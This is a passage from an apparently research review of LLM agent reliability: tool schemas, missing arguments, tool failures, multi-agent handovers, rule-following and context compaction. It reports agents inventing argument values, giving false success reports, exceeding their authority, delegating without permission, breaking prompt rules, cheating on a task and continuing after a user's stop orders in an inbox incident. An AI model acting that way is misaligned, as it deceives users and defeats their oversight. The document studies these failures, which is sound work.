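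Invalid calls fell from an average of 5.39 per run with prose to 3.72 with schemas, but calls that were valid but useless for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The model therefore wasted about as many calls in total, 6.3 per run with prose and 6.8 with schemas. The model solved no tasks in any condition, and the detailed error messages did not change these averages.

The model was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, and it was probably too weak to solve the eight test tasks with any documentation. Its failure to solve any of them therefore can't show whether schemas would help a capable agent succeed. The shift from malformed to pointless calls fits a result from *HobbyLM* (2026), which trained another small model. *HobbyLM* blocked every tool name and argument name that wasn't in the schema. This cut invented argument names from 3.8% to zero, but the share of calls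 that were entirely correct didn't change.

In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated an earlier study with 14 models and 8,560 trials, varying what the model writes to select tools. In one condition, the model made ordinary structured tool calls. In the other, it received a list of tools such as "Available discounts" and "Talk to a Human" and wrote YES or NO beside each, and a short program then read the answers.

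Selections were 62.3% correct with plain language and 47.4% correct with structured calls. Plain language produced 51 errors and structured calls 755, but 627 of the 755 came from two models, Qwen3-VL and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B has no built-in support for tool calls and failed all 320 of its structured trials. Among the other twelve models, there were 128 errors with structured calls and 51 with plain language, a much smaller difference than the 93% reduction that Somma and colleagues report. GPT-5 did about equally well both ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 34 points better with structured calls, though its data were partial.

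Some structured failures probably come from the software between the model and its tools. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) kept a model's weights the same and changed only the adapter that turns its output into tool calls. The model's score on one set of simple tasks rose from 0.00 to 0.96. It had been writing text that looked like calls, but the first adapter reported none of them. An unfamiliar format can have a similar effect. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 on a test of tool calls with no examples and 61.6 with three. Somma and colleagues suspect a problem of this kind behind Claude Sonnet 4's structured score of 18.8%.

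Sigdel and Baral's results don't conflict with those of Somma and colleagues, because a developer can write a tool's documentation as a schema and still let the model name the tool in plain words. The plain-language method also had an easier task, because none of its tools took arguments. A YES was enough to run one, whereas read_message needs an argument that identifies the message. The list also included a line for thinking and made the model consider every tool in turn, which may have helped as much as the change of format, since reasoning before formatting can improve accuracy. For tools with arguments, a developer could let the model choose a tool in plain language and then ask for the arguments in a second, structured step, but neither study tested that.

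### When a value is missing

Users often leave out something a tool requires. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) measured how often models make up the missing value. They gave nine open-weight models, with reasoning on and off, requests for 157 tools used in medical imaging and biology. Between 5.5% and 19.7% of the calls contained at least one value that appeared nowhere in the request or the tool's schema. Most of these values were settings the user hadn't mentioned, such as file paths. The tool runs with the invented setting, so there is no visible failure, and later steps build on the result.

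In 174 of the requests, Tzanis and Klontzas left out a value that the tool required. The worst model setting invented the value in 62.1% of these requests, and the most accurate one in 27.6%. The models ran on a single graphics card and had no system prompt, so they had no instruction to ask for missing values. The study counted a response as correct only if the agent called the right tool and left the missing value blank, which happened in at most 5.7% of cases. A clarifying question such as "Which file do you mean?" was therefore marked wrong, although most users would welcome it.

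Their own system turns each argument into a multiple-choice question, with options drawn from the request and the schema plus "not specified". It made 10,888 calls without inventing a value. It could still choose the wrong option, and in a few cases it filled an argument the user hadn't specified with a value given for something else.

An agent should look up what it can, then ask the user about the rest. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and its context together don't determine which actions the user wants. If the user says "delete the message from Anna", the agent should search first, because searching is harmless. If there is only one message from Anna, the search shows which one the user means. If there are three, the agent should ask before deleting any.

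The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely cited ranking of models' tool use, defines the correct response in much the same way but doesn't score it. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scoring program checks nothing on the turn where information is missing. The simulated user reads from a script and can't answer questions, so a model that asks again on a later turn can fail the whole item.

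The leaderboard also contains complete versions of the same requests, so Liu and Han built 223 matched pairs. In each pair, the model should make a change when the information is there and hold back when it is missing. They scored each model by averaging its success rates on the two halves, so a model that always acts or never acts scores 50%. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of complete requests and held back on 78.0% of incomplete ones. Its score of 80.7% was the best of seven models, but under the official scoring it ranked sixth on the same incomplete requests. Across the seven, models tried to change something on 22% to 48% of the incomplete requests. Some of those attempts were reasonable. For example, a model that no longer had its tool for moving files could copy the file and delete the original.

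A sentence in the prompt changes how often a model acts on incomplete requests. Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act and not to ask questions, and it then acted on 97.8% of complete requests but held back on only 65.9% of incomplete ones. Its judgement was no better or worse overall, yet its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points. They told another model, gemma-4-31B-it, to ask before guessing. It then held back on 70.9% of incomplete requests, up from 59.2%, and only slightly more often on complete ones, but its official score fell in three of the four categories. Tuning a prompt to this leaderboard therefore tends to produce an agent that guesses.

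Agents are much less likely to stop over a missing restriction than over a missing goal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, making the goal, context or restrictions vague or leaving them out. Without a clear goal, the share of runs that finished the task fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents paused to ask. Without clear restrictions, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the share that stayed within the intended restrictions fell by 73.0. Much of that drop isn't disobedience, because the scoring included rules the agent had no way of knowing. Nothing showed the agents that a restriction was missing, so they had no reason to ask. A tool's schema doesn't show this either, because it has required fields for inputs such as a message_id and a date but not for permission.

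A developer can write a rule against guessing. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) includes the line "Never invent missing arguments, IDs, paths, amounts, dates" in its prompt, but it also forces the model to call a particular tool. If a required value is missing, the model can't both obey the rule and make a valid call. The rule needs to allow an alternative, such as replying with a question.

### What the agent learns after the call

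An agent can make a valid call to the right tool and still not know what happened. Suppose the email assistant has permission to send mail, but its attempt to send a message times out. It should send the message again if it never went out, but not if it went out and only the confirmation was lost. Wang points out that when both cases look the same to the model but call for different actions, no amount of reasoning can guarantee the right choice.

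A tool's developer can fix this by letting the agent check, for instance, whether the message was sent. The developer can also make repetition harmless by having the server send the message only once, even if it receives a second request with the same identifier. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Archiving a message is already idempotent, but sending one is idempotent only if the developer makes it so.

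Wang tested such features with three models: Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each comparison kept the task, model and injected fault the same and changed only what the tool's interface offered.

| What the interface added | Fault | Result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A way to resume the same call | Connection interrupted | Recovery up 100 |
| A lasting record of the call's progress | Running program loses its state | Recovery up 100 |
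| Protection against repeated effects | Reply lost after the action took effect | Duplicate actions down 56.9 |
| Checks before making a change | Data or permissions changed in the meantime | Unsafe changes down 50.0 |
| A way to verify the outcome | Tool reports the wrong outcome | False final reports down 27.8 |

The two results of 100 points were almost guaranteed, because Wang removed the means of recovery and then tested whether agents recovered. The last three are more informative, because a careful model might have coped without help and often didn't. Verification helped some models much more than others. Wang caused all these faults on purpose, so the figures don't show how often an agent would meet them in normal use.

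MCP covers only part of this. According to *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026), a failed tool call typically returns an error flag and some explanatory text. The flag doesn't indicate whether the client should try again, correct an argument, wait or call for a person. The July 2026 revision of MCP added lasting identifiers for long-running jobs and operations to check on or cancel them, but Wang notes that it still leaves each tool's author to define whether an action is safe to repeat and what would prove that it worked.

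Agents handle a tool's clear refusal better than incomplete data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs in which a tool failed. Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of runs still reached the right result, and 6% to 26% ended with a false answer stated as fact. Agents tended to report the failure honestly when a tool denied access, but the share of false answers rose as high as 38% when it returned incomplete data. A monitor that checked the agents' work against the tools' output and told them what to correct reduced the share of false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

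This can happen to the email assistant whenever search_messages stops at 50 results. If the tool returns only those 50, nothing indicates that the mailbox holds 4,000 more, and the model may tell the user that there is no invoice from the plumber. Including the total number of matches in the result would show that the search was incomplete.

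## Does dividing work into roles and stages make agents more reliable?

A single agent with a long prompt and many tools has to keep track of everything at once. Many developers therefore divide the job into stages that one model works through in order, or among several agents with their own prompts. Each stage or agent can then have a shorter prompt and fewer tools, but it may have less information about what the user asked for.

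### Three ways to divide a job

The simplest way to divide the work is into a fixed sequence of stages. A developer could write a system prompt telling the email assistant to search the inbox, write its suggestions, wait for the user's approval, and only then make changes. If one model does all of this in one conversation, the user's request stays in its context at least until the harness compacts it. However, the model can skip a stage, because only the prompt sets the order. The developer can instead run each stage as a separate call and feed the output of one into the next. Software then guarantees the order, but a later stage receives only what the earlier ones wrote.

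In a planner-executor design, the model writes a plan in one call and carries out the steps in later calls. The executor may receive a step such as "archive the old newsletters" without the user's original message. If the user wrote "suggest what could go", the executor has no way to detect that the planner turned a request for advice into an order.

A developer can also write separate role prompts for several agents, such as a researcher, a writer and a reviewer. The agents message each other directly or through an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and combines the results. Any of these messages can leave out a limit the user set. A limit can also be missed because neither of two roles is told to check it. If the writer is told to follow the reviewer's advice and the reviewer is told to check the tone, they may draft and polish a reply that the user never asked anyone to send.

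### A reader and an actor

Suppose the developer splits the email assistant into two agents, a reader and an actor. The reader can call search_messages and read_message, and its prompt contains instructions for judging whether a message is worth keeping. The actor can call archive_message and delete_message, and is instructed in its prompt to make the changes the user has approved.

The reader can't delete anything, even if it misunderstands a request, because the harness gives it no tool for that. Splitting the roles also lets software check the work between them. If the reader passes the actor a list of message IDs, a program can confirm that every ID exists and that the user approved each change, then block the actor from changing any other message.

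These checks depend on what the handover contains. Suppose the user replies, "Fine, but keep anything from my daughter's school." If the reader applies the exception and passes on the remaining IDs, the actor doesn't need to know about the school. But if the reader passes on "the user approved clearing out the newsletters", the actor will clear out the school's newsletter too.

Even a list of IDs can fail to show whether the user approved each change. An entry marked "delete" could be a suggestion or an order, and an actor whose only role is to make changes will probably treat it as an order. The list needs a separate approval field, which the harness should fill in from the user's reply because a model could get it wrong.

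### What a handover can lose

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a general argument against dividing work. Let C be everything a single agent would have in its context, Y the correct answer, and M the messages that a divided system produces from C and passes on. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

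I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about Y. Anyone who holds C could write M themselves and then answer from it, so the best possible answer from C is at least as good as the best possible answer from M.

The argument also applies if Y is whether the user permitted an action. An actor that receives only the handover can't recover a limit that the reader left out. The developer can avoid this loss by putting the limit in the actor's own prompt or by sending the user's original words along with the list.

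The inequality applies to a model that makes the best possible use of its context, but real models often use long contexts badly. Tran and Kiela therefore expect dividing the work to become competitive when the context is long or noisy. This is a good reason to have a separate reader, which could, for example, read 4,000 messages and pass on 40 lines.

They tested the argument on questions that require several linked facts. A single agent and five designs that divide the work each got the same total budget of thinking tokens. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for any design to reason usefully.

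*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that when every agent receives the same evidence, their discussion can't add any information about the answer beyond what the evidence already contains. Discussion may still help if a model hasn't reasoned enough about the evidence, but more reasoning by one agent might help too. Giving agents different evidence doesn't guarantee a gain, because they have to share it and use it properly. In one of the paper's experiments, each agent saw only some of the clues to a four-choice question, and the debating agents scored below chance.

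### Which tasks gain from division

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs across six benchmarks and nine models, for a total of 260 configurations. They kept the tools, task prompts and total number of steps the same. The multi-agent designs did 0.3% worse than the single agent on average, but the results varied widely between tasks.

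The largest gains were in financial analysis, where the success rate rose from 0.349 with a single agent to 0.631 with an orchestrator. One agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. These topics were largely independent, so the agents could work on them in parallel.

The largest losses were in planning how to craft objects in Minecraft, where the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best team 34.6% and the worst 17.0%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, had another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and left the only necessary step to a third. For the email assistant, several agents could judge different batches of mail at once, but suggesting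 a deletion, getting approval and deleting the message have to happen in that order.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. On a benchmark of real software repairs, where the single agent scored 52.2%, all four multi-agent designs did worse. The 45% threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. On a set of command-line tasks, the single agent scored 34.4%, well below the threshold, yet adding an orchestrator cut the score to 27.8%.

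The study can't show whether giving each agent fewer tools helps, because every design had the same tools. Giving each agent fewer tools may be the best reason to split the email assistant.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues report that independent agents, whose answers the system joined together without checking, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked them. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often a team fails. The study also compared the share of tasks failed, and the multi-agent designs' rate was about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

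### Paying for the extra calls

A team usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so a higher score may come from the extra computation. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a planner, an executor and a critic that all ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model. They improved the role prompts with an automatic search and allowed the same total number of model calls for improving the team as for improving a single agent.

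On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent used 18.0. The search improved the executor's prompt but left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and neither role changed the executor's decisions. The test used only one small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the roles.

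Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's review of nine studies found the same problem more widely. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one answer from a single agent, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single agent answered several times and took a vote. One of the nine studies, by Choi et al., covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five answers with no discussion 74.7%.

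The vote was also much cheaper. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

single answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. With five agents, two rounds and r of one half, that comes to 20 answers.

### Where teams break down

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the best-known study of failures in multi-agent systems, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures in 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 types. Disobeying the task specification accounted for 11.8% of the failures, disobeying the role specification for 1.5%, loss of context for 2.8%, and withholding information from another agent for 0.85%.

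Agents leaving their roles were therefore a small part of the problem. The low figures for lost information are harder to interpret because a language model labelled the traces, and it could more easily detect a missing message than a limit that nobody had passed on. The systems also ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

Cemri and colleagues then tested two fixes. Clearer role prompts raised task success by 9.4%, so vague roles do some harm, but adding a verification step raised it more, by 15.6%.

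*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends checks in three places: the specification each agent receives, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for deciding that the job is finished. In one case described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. An actor could make the same mistake with the email reader's list by treating a guess based on a subject line as a considered judgement.

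Some handovers fail simply because a model doesn't follow the required format. The AgentVerse framework, for example, begins by asking a model to name a fixed number of agents in a set format. When *MASLab* (2025) tested it with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, format errors caused 22% to 57% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Constrained decoding should prevent many of these errors.

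### Fewer out-of-scope runs, and fewer finished tasks

Most of these studies measure task success, but Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, also measured how often agents exceeded their authority. They designed each of their benchmark's 648 tasks so that the agent could finish it without exceeding its authority, but would also have tempting, unauthorised actions available. They ran four models in three harnesses. The first used plain tool calls. The second used ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, acts and reads the result before continuing. The third was a planner-executor built with LangChain, a common agent framework.

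For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, switching from plain tool calls to the planner-executor cut the rate of out-of-scope runs from 0.61 to 0.08, but the success rate among runs that stayed in scope fell from 0.94 to 0.23. At these rates, out of 100 runs with plain tool calls, about 61 went out of scope, 37 finished the task within scope, and 2 or 3 stayed in scope without finishing. With the planner-executor, about 8 went out of scope, 21 finished within scope, and 71 stayed in scope without finishing.

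The agent exceeded its authority less often mostly because it failed more often. An agent that never reaches the customer records can't read too many of them. A real safety gain would turn out-of-scope runs into ones that finish the task properly, but the number of runs that finished properly also fell.

The table below gives both figures for each model and harness, as percentages of all runs.

| Model | Plain: out of scope / finished in scope | ReAct: out of scope / finished in scope | Planner-executor: out of scope / finished in scope |
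|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61 / 37 | 30 / 46 | 8 / 21 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 43 / 53 | 33 / 44 | 26 / 31 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 39 / 43 | 36 / 37 | 7 / 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 / 34 | 7 / 29 | 21 / 19 |

Cao and colleagues attribute most of the apparent improvement to lost capability. This fits the results for the planner-executor, which lowered the share of properly finished tasks for all four models and made Llama go out of scope more often. This may be because the executor received steps without the original request, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

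Lost capability may not fully explain the drop in out-of-scope runs, though. Among Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's successful runs, the share that went out of scope also fell, from about 60% with plain tool calls to about 12% with the planner-executor. The tasks it completed with the planner-executor may have been easier ones, with less reason to go out of scope. ReAct also did better with this model than the general conclusion suggests. It halved the out-of-scope rate and raised the share of runs that finished within scope from 37% to 46%, the only case in the table where both improved.

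The planner-executor's success rates were so low that this implementation may be part of the reason, and a better one might keep more of the benefit. The benchmark also doesn't cover agents that delegate work to other agents, so it can't show whether separate role prompts would do better or worse.

### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for complaints about delegated work in 163,487 Reddit posts. They found 6,623 reported failures. In 52 (0.8%), an agent acted outside its assigned role. One user wanted recommendations from an advisory agent, but it began rewriting the content. Another 42 (0.6%) involved delegation that the user hadn't authorised.

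Unauthorised delegation includes creating unnecessary sub-agents, which are agents that take on part of the job. It also includes giving a sub-agent more access than the task requires, even when the user has agreed to the delegation. For example, a user might let the email assistant delegate the sorting of newsletters, and the assistant might then give the sub-agent permission to delete anything in the mailbox.

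Users complained much more often that an agent departed from the expected way of doing a task, including from a plan they had approved. Mittal and colleagues counted 763 such reports, 11.5% of the total. An approved plan gives the user something to check the work against, but the agent may still depart from it.

These counts don't show how common each failure is. People choose what to post, the posts came disproportionately from coding communities, and the automatic classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified. In a follow-up study, Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 people rating each type. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it.

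The participants rated unauthorised delegation as among the more serious failures and the harder ones to notice. A user who sees only the main agent's final report is unlikely to learn which permissions that agent passed on. As a longer-term remedy, participants most often proposed changing the agent's instructions, but for failures in which an agent misjudged the limits of its authority, they tended to propose changing its permissions.

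## How many of the rules in a prompt do agents follow, and for how long?

A handover can drop a rule before it reaches the agent that needs it, but agents also break rules that are still in their prompts. How often they do so is hard to measure, because an agent that complies with a rule might have behaved the same way without it. If the user asks the email assistant to sort her newsletters, it will almost certainly comply with "Do not send mail", but it probably wouldn't have sent any mail without that rule either.

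### Obedience and coincidence

*Harness-IF*, the benchmark that distinguishes six instruction surfaces, tries to separate rules an agent obeys from rules it satisfies by coincidence. Huang and colleagues wrote 60 multi-turn coding jobs with 25 to 35 rules each, such as a ban on leaving cache files behind or a requirement to end with a short summary. Twelve models did every job three times. Each run produced one verdict for every rule that applied, so a rule about configuration changes didn't count if the agent had no reason to change a configuration. In a typical job, 10 to 27 of the rules could produce a verdict. The share of rules followed ranged from 72.1% for StepFun-3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7.

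Those figures include rules that the models would have followed unprompted. To identify these rules, Huang and colleagues ran tasks on nine models with a rule left out, then labelled the rule according to what at least five of the models did. This determined the labels of 287 of the 642 rules in their library. The other labels come from earlier annotation, some of it of unknown origin.

Against-prior accuracy counts only the rules that oppose what models do by default. Suppose a prompt has ten rules and the agent would follow six of them without being told. If it ignores the prompt completely, its ordinary accuracy is still 60%, but its against-prior accuracy is zero. Against-prior accuracy is therefore the better test of whether the prompt changed anything.

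Every model scored lower on against-prior rules than on all rules combined, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, and the best score fell to 78.6%. This comparison understates the gap, because against-prior rules made up about half of all the verdicts and so lowered overall accuracy too. Accuracy on against-prior rules averaged about 12 points lower than on the other rules. Claude Opus 4.7 followed roughly 94% of the other rules and 79% of the against-prior ones.

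Even 79% may slightly overstate the prompt's effect. The labels reflect what most of the nine models did, so a particular model may follow some of these rules by default. A more direct test would run each model with and without each rule and measure the difference.

The exact percentages are also uncertain because another language model, GPT-5.2, helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues tried a different judge on a small sample, the two judges agreed only 62.1% of the time. But the against-prior gap doesn't depend on the judge. It averaged 13.1 points among verdicts that software alone decided, although those verdicts cover a different mix of rules.

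### Which rules fail most

Rules about the agent's output had the lowest pass rate in *Harness-IF*, at 70.9%, and 11 of the 12 models did worst on them. Rules setting numerical limits had the highest, at 82.6%. Models followed 90.6% of stated preferences but 76.0% of requirements and prohibitions, perhaps because preferences more often match what a model would do anyway.

Agents broke 23.8% of the demands in their prompts and 20.8% of the prohibitions and upper limits, so they followed prohibitions and limits only slightly more reliably. In 77.1% of the failures, the agent had left out something it should have done, mostly because the prompts contained about three times as many demands as prohibitions and limits.

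### What happens as rules pile up

If an agent follows each rule with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all n rules with probability

pⁿ

At Claude Opus 4.7's overall accuracy of 85.9%, the chance of following every rule would be 22% for 10 rules and 1.7% for 27, if each rule is followed independently. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also found in tests that models were fairly accurate on individual rules, but the share of answers that satisfied every rule fell steadily as rules were added.

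The number of rules also affects p. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier work, including IFScale, a 2025 test in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them. Some models stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then dropped quickly, while others declined from the start. A developer who adds rules one at a time may therefore see no harm until the prompt has too many.

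Kutomanov tried to give each model a single number for how many rules it can follow. In his test, each rule requires replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, so all rules are equally hard and software can check every replacement. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but the number fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. The limit therefore depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are. These figures don't give a limit for an ordinary system prompt, because GPT-4o mini is old and small and real rules differ in difficulty.

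*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five newer models with between 10 and 160 rules at once, covering matters such as paragraph counts and forbidden words. By 80 rules, almost every answer from every model broke at least one. Rewriting the rules as prose, a table or a bulleted list didn't help. At 160 rules, moving them between the system prompt and the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one.

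The result at 80 rules sounds worse than it is, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of cases. A score for perfect answers also counts a missing paragraph and a deleted mailbox as equal failures, though what matters is which rules the model breaks.

One remedy is to run the agent without a rule and delete the rule if nothing changes. This works for a rule that applies in every run, such as one about tone, but it is risky for a prohibition that matters once in a thousand runs, because a short test would make the prohibition look unnecessary.

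### Why agents break rules

In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when a coding agent breaks a rule. They collected the kinds of instruction developers really give, such as "reproduce the bug before fixing it", and attached about eight to each of 358 programming tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Cline, followed 70.1% of the individual rules but satisfied the whole checklist, including the required order of steps, in 19.0% of tasks.

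If failures were independent, an agent with that accuracy would follow all eight rules in about 6% of tasks. The actual figure is three times as high, which suggests that broken rules cluster in the same tasks. The formula above therefore underestimates how often agents follow every rule. Clustering also means that an agent that breaks one rule has probably broken others.

Completing a task is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the tasks, but in at least 24.6% of all tasks it produced a working solution and still failed one or more checklist items.

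Zhu and colleagues then used a language model to assign a cause to each of 20,726 failures by 14 combinations of model and harness. The examples in the right-hand column apply their categories to the email assistant.

| Cause | Share of failures | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | 38.2% | The assistant labels messages and never mentions the rule against it |
| Noticed but outweighed | 21.9% | It opens every message to be thorough, despite a rule to open only unclear ones |
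| Partly followed | 14.5% | It gives reasons for some suggestions but not others |
| Misunderstood | 13.3% | It takes "my daughter's school" to mean only the head teacher's address |
| Harness got in the way | 6.9% | The harness cuts the rule out of the model's input |
| Beyond its ability | 5.2% | It has to judge an attachment that it can't read |

Clearer wording should help when agents misunderstand a rule, but misunderstandings account for a small share of broken rules. An agent that overlooks a rule may need a reminder when the rule applies, and one that weighs the rule against the task may need to be told which comes first. No prompt will help an agent that lacks the ability to follow the rule.

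The labels are informed guesses, because the model that assigned them worked from the rule and the judge's reasoning and couldn't observe what the agent had noticed. An agent may consider a rule without mentioning it, so the first category could be too large. The share of failures attributed to the harness is probably too small. GPT-5.4-Mini passed 58.5% of checks in one harness and 30.8% in another, and that difference must come from the harness even if many failures look like inattention.

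The causes also varied with the kind of rule. Agents broke rules about procedure and testing mostly because they overlooked them. For rules limiting how much of the code they could change, the most common label was "noticed but outweighed". If the labels are right, repeating such a limit won't do much, because the agent has already registered it and given the repair priority.

Agents found rules about order especially hard to follow. They passed 46.7% of the checks that required one step before another, compared with 58.1% of those that required two things together. The true rate for ordered steps may be lower, because the judge sometimes accepted steps in the wrong order. The email assistant's most important rule, to get approval before deleting, is a rule about order.

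Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, give examples from a fictional company's business software. One policy required an employee's days off to be consecutive, and the agent ignored it when planning a holiday. Another allowed purchases only from American vendors. The agent understood this rule, but its program picked vendors with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database had a country field. This failure doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories in the table, because the agent both understood the rule and had the means to apply it. The agent almost always reported success, so its reports couldn't be used to tell whether it had complied.

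### Rules over a long conversation

In the studies so far, the rules were mostly in place from the start, but in ordinary use people add and change rules as the work goes on. To test this, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 software projects, averaging seven turns each, for *MTAC-IFBench*. A policy file contained up to eight rules that applied throughout a project, and each user message could add or change up to two more. Eleven models worked through the projects in Claude Code. The table shows the percentage of rules that four of them followed at different stages.

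| Model | Turns 1–2 | Turns 5–6 | Turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4 | 76.8 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6 | 67.7 | 58.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4 | 62.5 | 49.7 |

All eleven models got worse, but the two strongest declined mostly in the early turns and then held fairly steady. The share of turns in which GLM-5.2 followed every rule fell much further, from 27.6% to 2.6%. Part of the decline is probably because the number of rules and the size of the project both grow with each turn. The last column covers fewer projects because not all of them reached ten turns.

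Agents can become less likely to follow even a single rule as a conversation goes on. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a test of 50-turn conversations in which accuracy on a single rule fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. With several rules at once, accuracy fell by more than 38%.

Rules in the policy file lasted better than rules in the user's messages, and Wen and colleagues recommend putting important rules in that file. Project files also ranked near the top in a small pilot of conflicting instructions by Huang and colleagues. The evidence for the recommendation is indirect, because the policy file and the messages contained different rules. Testing the same rule in both places would show how much of the difference comes from location.

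Replacing a rule was harder for the agents than adding one. Wen and colleagues think the old rule keeps interfering, which is plausible because both rules stay in the history. If the user first says "keep receipts for a year" and later changes it to "keep receipts for three months", the model has to work out each time that the second cancels the first. In SEQUOR, by contrast, replacing a rule brought compliance back to its starting level, but compliance then fell faster than before. The new rule may benefit at first from being recent, and the old one may interfere more as the conversation continues. Editing the old line in a policy file, instead of adding a new one below it, avoids the problem.

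### What a summary leaves out

In the longest jobs, a rule may disappear from the context. Harnesses usually compact a conversation when it fills 90% to 95% of the context window. The harness prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the history, and starts again with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. A rule that the user typed into the conversation therefore remains only if the model includes it in the summary.

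Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked three such rules through a programming task. The agent had to recreate an existing program without copying it, using the internet or building on the original. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two. The model writes each summary from the one before, so a lost rule doesn't come back unless someone states it again.

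The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, so a better prompt may not be enough. Results varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.73.

These agents compacted more often than they normally would, because Salle and colleagues set a low threshold to study repeated summaries. They also looked at 44 real coding sessions, where 81% of the user's instructions survived the next summary. Instructions about what to build were missing 6.2% of the time, compared with 35.9% for instructions about how to work and 36.8% for instructions about what to leave alone.

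Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature by looking at its own files, but those files don't record an instruction like "don't touch the payment code". For the same reason, a benchmark that scores the finished product can fail to detect that the agent has lost such an instruction. The threshold made almost no difference to task scores for the two models with the largest context windows.

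When a summary omits a rule, the agent doesn't necessarily go on to break it. In the programming task, the agents that cheated started doing so before the first compaction, so a missing rule can't explain why they started.

### The inbox, repeated a hundred times

The best-known case in which a lost rule may have caused harm involves Summer Yue's inbox. Yue said that compaction removed her instruction, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes that explanation to her. But in a follow-up quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet."

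In the screenshot that Willison reproduced, Yue sent three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, and the agent kept running commands. Compaction can't explain this, because no earlier summary could have removed new messages. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its turn, but the screenshot doesn't show whether it did.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether her explanation could be right. The researchers told an agent running gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to". After the harness compacted the conversation, they sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that told the agent to carry on but did not approve any deletion.

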